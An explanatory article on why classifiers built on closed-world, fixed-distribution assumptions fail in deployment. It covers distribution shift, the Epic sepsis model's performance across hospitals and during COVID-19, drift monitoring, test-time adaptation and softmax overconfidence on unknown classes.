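# Why machine learning built for a fixed, closed world fails in deployment, and what adversarial and lifelong learning do about it

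## The assumptions built into classical supervised learning

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as hospital scans with their diagnoses or envelopes whose zip codes clerks have typed in. Training produces a model, which then labels new scans or envelopes. When the answer comes from a list of categories, or classes, the task is called classification and the model a classifier. Much of the field's theory assumes that training happens once, before the model is used, and that the data it later receives will be like the training data.

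Real use departs from these assumptions in ordinary ways. Hospitals buy new scanners, new diseases appear, and people who profit from a wrong answer look for inputs that produce one. Three research areas each give up a different assumption. Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, aims to flag inputs unlike the training data. Continual learning, or lifelong learning, aims to let a model keep learning without losing earlier abilities. Adversarial learning studies models under attack, and its main defence, adversarial training, trains the model on inputs that an attack has altered to cause errors.

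### The standard recipe

The usual mathematical statement of supervised learning comes from statistical learning theory. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* builds it from three components. A generator draws inputs x independently from a fixed but unknown distribution P(x). A supervisor assigns an answer y to each input according to a conditional distribution P(y|x), which is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine supplies a set of functions f(x, w), where w are the adjustable parameters, such as the connection weights in a neural network. The generator and supervisor together define a joint distribution P(x, y), or P for short. In classification, every y belongs to a fixed label set Y, such as the digits 0 to 9.

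Learning means choosing w, and the choice needs a yardstick. A loss L(y, f(x, w)) measures how bad an output is when the right answer is y; the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The quantity to minimise is the risk, the expected loss over everything P can produce:

R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y)

With the 0–1 loss this is just the probability of error. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P. Empirical risk minimisation replaces it with the average loss on the n training examples and picks the w that makes this average smallest:

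E(w) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

The developer then measures the chosen model's error on a held-out test set, examples kept out of training, and releases the model if the error is low enough. After release, w stays fixed. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a review of the alternatives, lists this freezing at deployment among the assumptions behind most existing studies.

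A neural classifier does not produce a class name directly. For each input it computes one raw score per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the K logits into K positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs the most probable class. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the correct class has logit 2, and 2.41 if it has logit 0.

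The denominator sums over only the K listed classes, so their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input is. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as before. Softmax probabilities therefore show how much better one class fits than another, but not whether any of them fits well. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) makes the geometric point that a softmax layer partitions the whole input space among a fixed number of classes, although the finite training examples leave massive regions of it unexplored.

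### Four assumptions

Researchers group the assumptions of classical supervised learning differently. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) lists four things that conventional studies hold constant: the set of classes, the features that describe each example, the data distribution and the objective. Zhang and colleagues instead list a closed world, identically distributed data, and clean, plentiful data, and they put inputs designed by an attacker under the closed world. The absence of an attacker should be a separate assumption, because defending against one has little in common with handling new classes. Four assumptions matter for the remedies discussed here.

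One assumption is that training and deployment examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are all drawn independently from the same distribution P. Because the examples are independent, their joint probability is a product, whose logarithm is a sum, so a training loss can add up the losses of single examples. The shared distribution is the reason to expect a model with low error in training to have low error later. Any difference between the training distribution and the one met in use is called distribution shift. Zhou gives the example of a monitor that recognises forest diseases from sensor signals, which is built on summer data but meant to work in all seasons.

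The closed-world assumption is that every input a classifier meets in use belongs to one of the classes seen in training. *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification* (Fei and Liu, 2016) formalizes this as training a classifier on a fixed set of classes, C₁ to C_m, and then applying it only to data from those m classes. The assumption fails if, for example, an invasive insect brings a forest a disease that no one could have listed in advance. It can also fail when the i.i.d. assumption holds. Even if the distribution P never changes, a class that makes up one in 100,000 inputs will be missing from a random training sample of 10,000 about nine times in ten.

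The recipe also assumes no opponent. Vapnik's generator draws x without regard to the model, whereas an attacker studies the model before choosing x. Risk is an average over P, so it can be low even when the worst case is bad. A model that errs on one input in a million has negligible risk, but an attacker who finds that input can submit it every day. An attacker can also alter an ordinary input. Zhang and colleagues note that a small, specially designed change can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

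Finally, classical supervised learning assumes a single round of training, with all the data available before it starts. Zhou objects that in many large applications the data arrive as a stream. Storing all the data and retraining frequently may be impractical, while updating a neural network on only the new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

The remedies match these assumptions only roughly. Open-set recognition classifies inputs from known classes and rejects inputs from unknown ones. Class-incremental learning is continual learning in which new classes arrive over time and the model must choose among all the classes seen so far. A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, controls and may change, including a perturbation budget ε that limits the size of the change.

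| Assumption | Remedies that relax it | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|
| One unchanging distribution | Adaptation to recent data; continual learning if the change goes on. OOD detection can flag a shift but does not repair it | The next inputs resemble recent ones |
| A complete label set | Open-set recognition and OOD detection reject unknown inputs; class-incremental learning adds their classes | Unknown inputs look different enough from known ones, or someone labels them |
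| No opponent | Adversarial training | The attacker stays within the threat model |
| One round of training | Continual learning | The new data are trustworthy |

Most of the difficulty lies in the right-hand column. Zhou points out that open-set recognition rejects examples of a new class but doesn't try to teach the model that class, while earlier work on class-incremental learning mostly assumed that someone had already identified the new class. He also considers a shortcut, training a powerful network in advance on artificial examples that imitate every possible change. This works only where the developers know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how, and in most practical tasks they do not.

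### What a test score guarantees

In exchange for these restrictions the classical recipe offers a guarantee that is unusually strong and easy to state. Score each test example 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the examples are independent draws from P, and the developer settled on the classifier before looking at them, the scores behave like n tosses of a biased coin whose chance of heads is the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such tosses can stray. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives it in this form:

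Pr( |test error − true error| > ε ) < 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here ε is a margin of error, not an attacker's budget. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 10,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So with 95% confidence, the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured error, which means between 1.6% and 4.4% for a classifier with a measured error of 3%. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

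The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of classes, and it holds for any P. It does not apply to training error, because w was chosen during training to make errors on those examples rare. A bound based on training error therefore has to hold for every function the learner might have picked. Vapnik gives one for two-class problems in terms of the VC dimension h, the largest number of points that the available functions can label in every possible way. For linear rules on 99 measurements, h is 100, and with 10,000 training examples his bound gives a margin of about 25 percentage points, compared with 1.4 from the test set.

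The condition that the classifier comes first is easy to break, since it fails whenever the test result for one model influences the design of the next. If a laboratory instead fixed 10,000 models in advance and tested them all on the same 10,000 examples, the margin covering all of them at once would grow only to about 2.5 points. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn that repeatedly using a test set to guide design easily overfits it, and they propose a method for reusing one safely. Such reuse is routine. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

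Even a fresh test set drawn from P supports claims only about P. Hoeffding's inequality has no term for the distance between P and the data encountered in deployment. Suppose a classifier with a true error of 1% under P is deployed where one input in ten belongs to none of its classes. It gets all of those inputs wrong, so its overall error is 10.9% even if its error on the rest is still 1%. The original estimate remains correct for P, and a million more test examples from P would make it more precise but would not reveal the higher error in deployment.

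### Where "closed world" comes from

The phrase "closed world" was used in database logic before it was used in machine learning. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) asked what a question-answering system should conclude when it cannot find a fact. An airline's database lists the flights that exist, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a reader will conclude that the flight does not make that connection. A system that makes the closed-world assumption also treats any basic fact it cannot prove as false, whereas one that makes the open-world assumption treats a missing fact as unknown.

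Reiter gives an example with four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. For the query "who does not teach student B?", open-world logic returns no names, because nothing in the data proves that anyone does not. Closed-world logic returns the two teachers not recorded as teaching B. Getting the same answer from open-world logic would mean recording all eight negative facts too, and in a realistic database negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones. The closed-world convention avoids recording them, but it assumes total knowledge of the domain. It can also produce contradictions. If a database records that one of two statements is true, but not which, the system can prove neither and so treats both as false, which contradicts the record.

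In machine learning, the closed-world assumption is that the list of classes is complete. A classifier can therefore settle on one class because the other listed classes score poorly, whereas a database query returns "no" because a fact is missing. The classifier's assumption is closer to what Reiter's *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981) treated separately as domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. In computer vision, *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) used "closed set" for recognition in which all test classes are known at training time, and Fei and Liu later gave "closed world" the same meaning for text. Zhu and colleagues extend the term to include a stationary environment and a frozen model. The narrow meaning is more useful because it separates a failure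 of the label set from a change in P.

### Why the assumptions suited digit recognition

An airline can keep a complete list of its flights because it decides which ones to run. A classifier that reads zip codes also has a complete list of classes, since convention fixes the ten digits. Handwriting changes slowly, so last year's envelopes are a fair sample of next year's. People who address a letter generally want it to arrive, so they have little reason to mislead the classifier. Because the classes and the handwriting are both stable, one round of training can serve for a long time.

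Under these conditions the recipe gave researchers a common measure of progress. Vapnik reports results on a US Postal database of handwritten digits, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples, on which people have an error rate of about 2.5%. A five-layer network trained by empirical risk minimisation reached 5.1%, and methods that also controlled the capacity of the learning machine reduced this to 4.1%, 3.95% and finally 3.3%. The step from 4.1% to 3.95% is a difference of three test digits, far too few to rank two methods. The full drop from 5.1% to 3.3% is about 36 digits, which is more convincing. On MNIST, a later standard set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues report that convolutional networks, the usual design for images, easily exceed 99% accuracy.

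Zhang and colleagues call the assumptions reasonable in a controlled laboratory, and Zhou credits the simplification with much of the field's growth. But researchers have kept it for tasks that don't justify it. *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark for tables whose columns change between training and use, still describes traditional research as mostly assuming stable and predictable conditions. Those conditions don't hold in medicine, where new diseases emerge. Zhu and colleagues describe a model trained on the lung diseases known at the time, which could not reliably recognise COVID-19 when it appeared. A closed classifier like this has no output for the new disease, and its softmax still assigns all the probability to the known ones.

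## When the environment changes after training

The i.i.d. assumption has failed even in digit recognition. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Census workers wrote the training digits, and high-school students wrote the test digits. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out digits from the census workers did substantially worse on the students' digits. When Yann LeCun later built MNIST from the same material, he put digits from both groups in both the training and test sets. This made it fairer to compare algorithms, but a deployed system, such as one that reads envelopes for a post office, can't be trained on data from the future.

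### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and the standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices. Its mix of patients changes, even if patients with the same measurements are as likely to be ill as before. A model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly would still make the best possible predictions. Real models learn it well only where training examples were plentiful, so they tend to make more errors when the inputs shift toward cases that were rare in training.

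In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Influenza is more common in winter, for example, but its symptoms are much the same all year. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) requires only that P(y) change, whereas *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also requires P(x|y) to stay constant. The stricter definition is more useful because corrections for label shift assume that P(x|y) is constant.

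In concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Hospitals test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. According to the supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter, older tests were positive almost exclusively after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive ones can be positive in a variety of conditions. A model trained on the older tests would overestimate the probability of a heart attack when a newer test is positive.

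These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, a winter rise in influenza also raises the probability that a patient with a cough has it, so label shift usually changes P(y|x) too. Knowing the category also does little to show how to repair the model. The supplement describes a model for predicting intensive care deaths whose performance dropped suddenly when the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded even identical measurements differently, and the model worked across both systems once researchers had modified its inputs.

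### The same test at two prevalences

Label shift can make a model much less useful without changing how it classifies any individual patient. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones (its specificity). Its precision is the share of flagged patients who are sick. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients at two levels of prevalence, the proportion who have the disease.

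| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 95.0% |

When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the same test goes from two correct alarms for each false one to more than five false alarms for each correct one. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see a slight improvement, because the test does better on healthy patients, who now make up a larger share of those tested.

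If the new prevalence is known, the model's estimates are simple to correct. A patient's corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the new odds of disease in the population and divided by the old ones. A patient whose estimated risk was 50% at 10% prevalence has a risk of about 8% at 1% prevalence.

The hospital can estimate the new prevalence π without any diagnoses, because the share of patients who set off an alarm is 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π). If 5.85% of patients set off an alarm, π is 1%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed. If a new virus doubled the false-alarm rate to 10% while prevalence stayed at 1%, alarms would rise to 10.8% of patients and the hospital would wrongly estimate prevalence at 6.8%.

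### What unlabelled data can reveal

Domain adaptation is the study of how to carry a model from a source distribution S, where labels are available, to a target distribution T, where they are scarce or missing. Its best-known theoretical result is a bound from Ben-David and colleagues. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives it in the usual form:

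ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left-hand side is the error of a classifier h on the target. On the right, ε_S(h) is its error on the source, which we can measure on a labelled test set.

The divergence d(S, T), or d_HΔH(S, T) in full, compares the inputs. Any two classifiers from H, the set available to the learner, disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all such pairs. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) defines it without the factor of 2, so the bound there uses the whole divergence instead of half. Estimating the divergence requires no labels, but the same paper warns that finding the largest gap can be hard in practice. A common shortcut is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and treat its success as a sign of how far apart they are.

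The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H can achieve. Computing it would require target labels, so *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it non-estimable. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, so training on the source alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The classifier h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

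An extreme case shows why λ matters. Suppose a problem has two classes, and every label is reversed while the inputs stay the same. The divergence is zero, but each classifier's source and target errors add to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. No amount of unlabelled data could distinguish this reversal from no change.

*Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume λ is small, but that algorithms that change the distributions they learn from also change λ. For instance, a network could make two hospitals' data look alike by matching the sick patients of one with the healthy patients of the other, which would lower the divergence but raise λ.

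The bound can also be too pessimistic. If a new scanner prints a different border on every image, the divergence may be large even though borders don't affect the deployed model's predictions.

### How much accuracy models lose

The bound cannot predict how much a shift will harm performance, so researchers measure the harm on data that are time-stamped or shifted in some other way. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brought together naturally occurring shifts but did not index them by time. *Wild-Time* (2022) followed with seven datasets that change over time and an evaluation in which data arrive as a stream. Holzinger and Colletti cite its result on classifying scientific papers, where performance fell by roughly 20% when the test papers came from a later period. Neither continual learning nor methods designed to generalise across distributions closed much of the gap.

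Holzinger and Colletti then asked whether the type of network affects the rate of decline. They used 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews, and scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025. For each period they trained a model on all the data up to that point, then tested it on earlier and later periods.

Networks that relied on localised, highly distinctive features were the most accurate within the training period and lost accuracy fastest afterwards. Large pre-trained networks, frozen and fitted with a small new output stage, declined more gradually but started from a lower accuracy. A pre-trained network may therefore take years to overtake an initially more accurate one, or never overtake it, so a slower decline alone does not make it the better choice.

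Thomas and colleagues tested language models more directly. They trained separate models of 411 million parameters on individual years of web text and tested each on the other years. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here s is the training year and t is the test year. This excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and it was larger when models trained on older text were tested on newer text than in the reverse case. Deployment always involves the harder case. But part of the change in the data comes from how it was collected. The sharpest change in topics coincided with a 2017 expansion of Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections.

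Models this small, each trained on a single year, are weak evidence about the best current systems, so the researchers also tested two much larger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on dated questions. As the question dates got later, accuracy fell on predicting scientific citations but rose on questions about the news. The news questions stop in 2020, so the rise does not show that the models can handle events after their training. Later questions may have been easier, or the training data may have covered them better.

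In both tasks, recent scores predicted the next year's score better than older ones. The same held for 19 open-source models on 12 datasets, where using the latest year's score instead of the average of all past years cut the prediction error by about a third. The performance of large pre-trained models thus still depends on when the data is from, although the effect varies in size and even in direction.

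The loss can also be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008–2010.

### The Epic sepsis model

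Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs, and hospitals want to catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a health-records company, released a model that scores every patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Epic developed the first version on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this version as a regression with static coefficients, so it did not adapt to the hospital that used it.

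*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen sepsis case above a randomly chosen case without sepsis, compared with 50% for guessing. With the alert threshold at 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations yet missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

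Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the gap between those figures and the University of Michigan team's cannot measure change over time, because the two sets differ in place, period and definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces the gap to the definition. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition less meaningful but said its analysis was not wrong. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

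Results from other hospitals show that the sepsis model's performance varies by site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several conditions.

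The clear change over time came with COVID-19, months after the Michigan validation period ended. In April 2020 the university turned off the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the committee that made the decision, attribute the spurious alerts to changes in the patient population that altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

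*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to about 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, false alarms, or both. The study confirms the extra burden on staff, but it did not measure accuracy, so it does not show how much of that burden was due to concept drift.

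Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own historical data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. All four systems had tuned the new model, and Epic had also changed the algorithm, so the study cannot separate the effect of local tuning from that of the new algorithm.

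Differences between sites remained. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The model's precision also depended on how common sepsis was. Its specificity was higher at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at Oregon Health & Science University (96% against 88%), but its precision was lower (20% against 26%). Sepsis occurred in only 1.8% of the MetroHealth encounters analysed, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

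### Monitoring and retraining

Before relying on a model at a new site, a hospital can run it with the output hidden from clinicians and compare its predictions with what happens to patients. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this kind of local validation. It would reveal a poor fit like the one at Michigan but could not predict a pandemic, so monitoring has to continue after release.

Drift monitoring compares recent data with data from a reference period. The simplest form tracks inputs and outputs, such as the average age of patients, the share of missing laboratory results or the number of alerts per day, and uses a statistical test to flag differences that are unlikely to be due to chance. Because this needs no labels, it can detect a change within days, and a monitor of alert volume would have detected the one in spring 2020. With enough data, however, the test will also flag trivial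 differences, and it will miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

Tracking errors directly avoids both problems but requires knowing the correct answers. To estimate an error rate near 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 1,800 randomly chosen labelled cases. If its staff can review 20 cases a day, labelling them takes three months. Some labels would arrive late even with more staff, since a prediction that a patient will die within a year can take a year to check.

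Labels can also depend on the model. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the model's alerts may prompt those orders. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the measured accuracy, although the overall rate of sepsis did not change when the new model went into use.

Developers usually respond to a changed environment by retraining the model on newer labelled data, either on a schedule or when a monitor raises a warning. They must decide how far back the data should go, because a longer window provides more examples but includes some that are out of date. Delayed labels make this harder. If outcomes take six months to arrive, a model retrained today learns only from patients treated at least six months ago, and after an abrupt change it may have no relevant labels. Turning the model off, as Michigan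 did, may then be the safest response.

Retraining can also go wrong because the deployed model has altered the data. If its alerts lead to treatment that prevents kidney failure, the records will show high-risk patients with good outcomes, and a new model trained on those records may learn to rate similar patients as low-risk. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation based on intensive-care data in which models predicting kidney injury and death impaired their own performance and that of other models.

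The shortage of labels is less of a problem for language models, because each next word in a new document is the correct answer for the words before it. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a benchmark for updating language models this way as new web text appears. It scores them mainly by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. But the new text may itself come from language models. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on two web collections and found that the estimated share of machine-written text stayed flat until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, then rose sharply.

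### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the same unlabelled inputs it has to classify. *BayesTTA* (2025) describes the continual form, in which the model receives a batch of inputs at each step and immediately updates its parameters, without access to the original training data. The paper's own version also assumes that the distribution changes only by a limited amount between steps, so it suits gradual drift better than a sudden change, such as a new scanner.

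Without labels there is no cross-entropy loss to minimise, so the method needs a substitute. Tent, a method cited in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), uses the entropy of the model's own predictions:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. It is about 0.83 for the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier softmax example, and about 0.38 for 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Tent makes the network's predictions more confident by adjusting a small set of parameters that rescale and offset the network's internal signals. It also recalculates the average and spread of those signals from the current batch. This can correct for a change such as dimmer lighting, which affects images of every class in a similar way.

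However, entropy falls just as much when the favoured class is wrong, so an update can strengthen a mistake. An unusual mix of classes can also cause errors, because the batch averages then reflect the classes as well as the lighting. And if the meaning of the inputs has changed, as with the troponin test, unlabelled inputs contain no information that could correct the model.

The measured gains are often small. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compares seven adaptation methods for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Across ten image datasets, CLIP averaged 61.4% accuracy without adaptation and between 60.0% and 62.6% with it, depending on the method. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, six of the seven methods reduced accuracy by more than six points, and the worst lowered it from 38.7% to 23.3%. These datasets do not track change over time, but the results show that adaptation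 can make a model less accurate.

The intensive-care study used unlabelled data at an earlier stage, during retraining. It added unlabelled records from 1,500 patients seen in 2017–2019 to labelled records from 2008–2016. The resulting model missed about as many sepsis cases as one trained on the labelled records alone.

A small, regularly refreshed labelled sample would at least let an operator compare the adapted model with a frozen copy and go back to the copy if the copy does better. Without such a sample, the operator has no direct way to tell a helpful update from a harmful one, or from one an attacker has steered. Making the model more confident also doesn't help when an input belongs to a class that wasn't in its training data.

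## When an input belongs to no known class

A classifier trained to tell only cats, dogs and horses apart will give a zebra one of those three labels, all of which are wrong. *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Oza and Patel, 2019) uses this example to distinguish unknown classes that resemble the known ones, such as zebras and lions, from unrelated ones, such as bridges and bedrooms.

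They also measured the problem on COIL-100, a set of images of 100 objects. A network tested only on the classes it had trained on stayed near 100% accuracy. When they kept 15 known classes and added up to 85 unknown ones to the test, its performance fell significantly. Some fall was unavoidable, because a classifier that can't decline to answer gets every image of an unknown object wrong. With all 85 unknown classes included and every object appearing equally often, even a classifier that is perfect on its 15 classes is right on only 15% of the images.

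### Why a softmax classifier must answer

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so none of the probability can go to "none of these". Suppose a classifier that knows only horses, dogs and cats is shown a zebra, and it produces logits of 4 for horse, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of horse is 54.6/58.3, or about 94%. If the logits double to 8, 2 and 0, the probability rises to 99.7%. Neither figure is evidence that the animal is a horse, because softmax only compares the known classes with each other.

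The missing information is the probability that the input belongs to any known class at all:

P(horse | x) = P(horse | x, known class) × P(known class | x)

At best, the softmax output estimates the first factor on the right. The closed-world assumption sets the second factor to 100%. If the second factor is really 1%, the probability of horse is below 1%, even when the softmax output is 94%.

Standard training does not correct this, because every training example belongs to a known class. It also favours large logits. When a real horse produces logits of 4, 1 and 0, the cross-entropy loss is 0.066, and doubling the logits cuts it to 0.003. A network that already classifies its training examples correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits, unless a penalty on large weights limits their size.

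Zhang and colleagues attribute overconfident errors on new classes to the classifier's fixed list of classes. The list forces the classifier to choose a known class, but it doesn't explain the confidence, because with three classes the highest probability can be as low as one third. Nearly equal probabilities would not identify a new class either, since a blurred photograph of a known class, such as a dog, can produce them.

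### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in a common type of network, the gaps between logits eventually grow as an input moves farther from the training data, although one might expect them to shrink.

These networks consist of linear operations and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units are passing signals, the logit for class k is a linear function of the input x plus a constant, v_k·x + a_k, where v_k is a list of weights. These values depend on which units are passing signals, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights and constants.

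Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot leave a region and return to it later. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From then on,

z_k(αx) = α(v_k·x) + a_k

The gap between the top logit and any other grows in proportion to α, so the top probability approaches 1. For example, if the logits along the line are 4α, α and 0, moving from α = 1 to α = 2 doubles them, as in the zebra example, and α = 3 gives a top probability of 99.99%.

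The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the top score. More importantly, the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

Hein and colleagues tested image networks by scaling up random noise until confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They then moved the pixels back into the valid range. Confidence stayed above 95% on 98.7% of the noise images for the first network and on 99.9% of them for the second. Networks can therefore be highly confident about valid images that belong to no known class, although these images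 came from a deliberate search.

Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect. The MNIST network's average confidence was 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on clothing and 46% on unscaled noise. Its confidence fell as the images looked less like digits, so unknown classes that resembled digits were the most likely to receive a confident wrong answer. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers, so the difference was too small to separate the two reliably.

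Some classifiers do become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network computes its logits from the distance between an input and the training examples. Every logit approaches zero as the input moves away from all the examples, so the softmax probabilities approach equality. The ReLU network's growing confidence therefore comes from its logits and not from the softmax alone. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't prevent this growth, because a larger α cancels the division.

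### New classes and new appearances

A zebra is a new class for the animal classifier, while a horse in a night-time infrared image is a known class with a new appearance. Both differ from the training data, but the classifier should reject the zebra and still recognise the horse. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) uses infrared images to explain why running an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector before an ordinary classifier is not always enough. The detector may reject a known species because the image looks different, or accept a new species that closely resembles a known one.

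What counts as a new class also depends on the labels. Security analysts group malicious software (malware) into families of related programs. A new family is a new class for a model that classifies malware by family, but it is a new form of a known class for a model that only separates malicious files from harmless ones.

*FARM* (2026) makes this distinction in its tests on Windows malware, using one group of families that evolve and another that is absent from training. It calls the arrival of the absent families "label drift", as distinct from label shift, in which the known classes only become more or less common.

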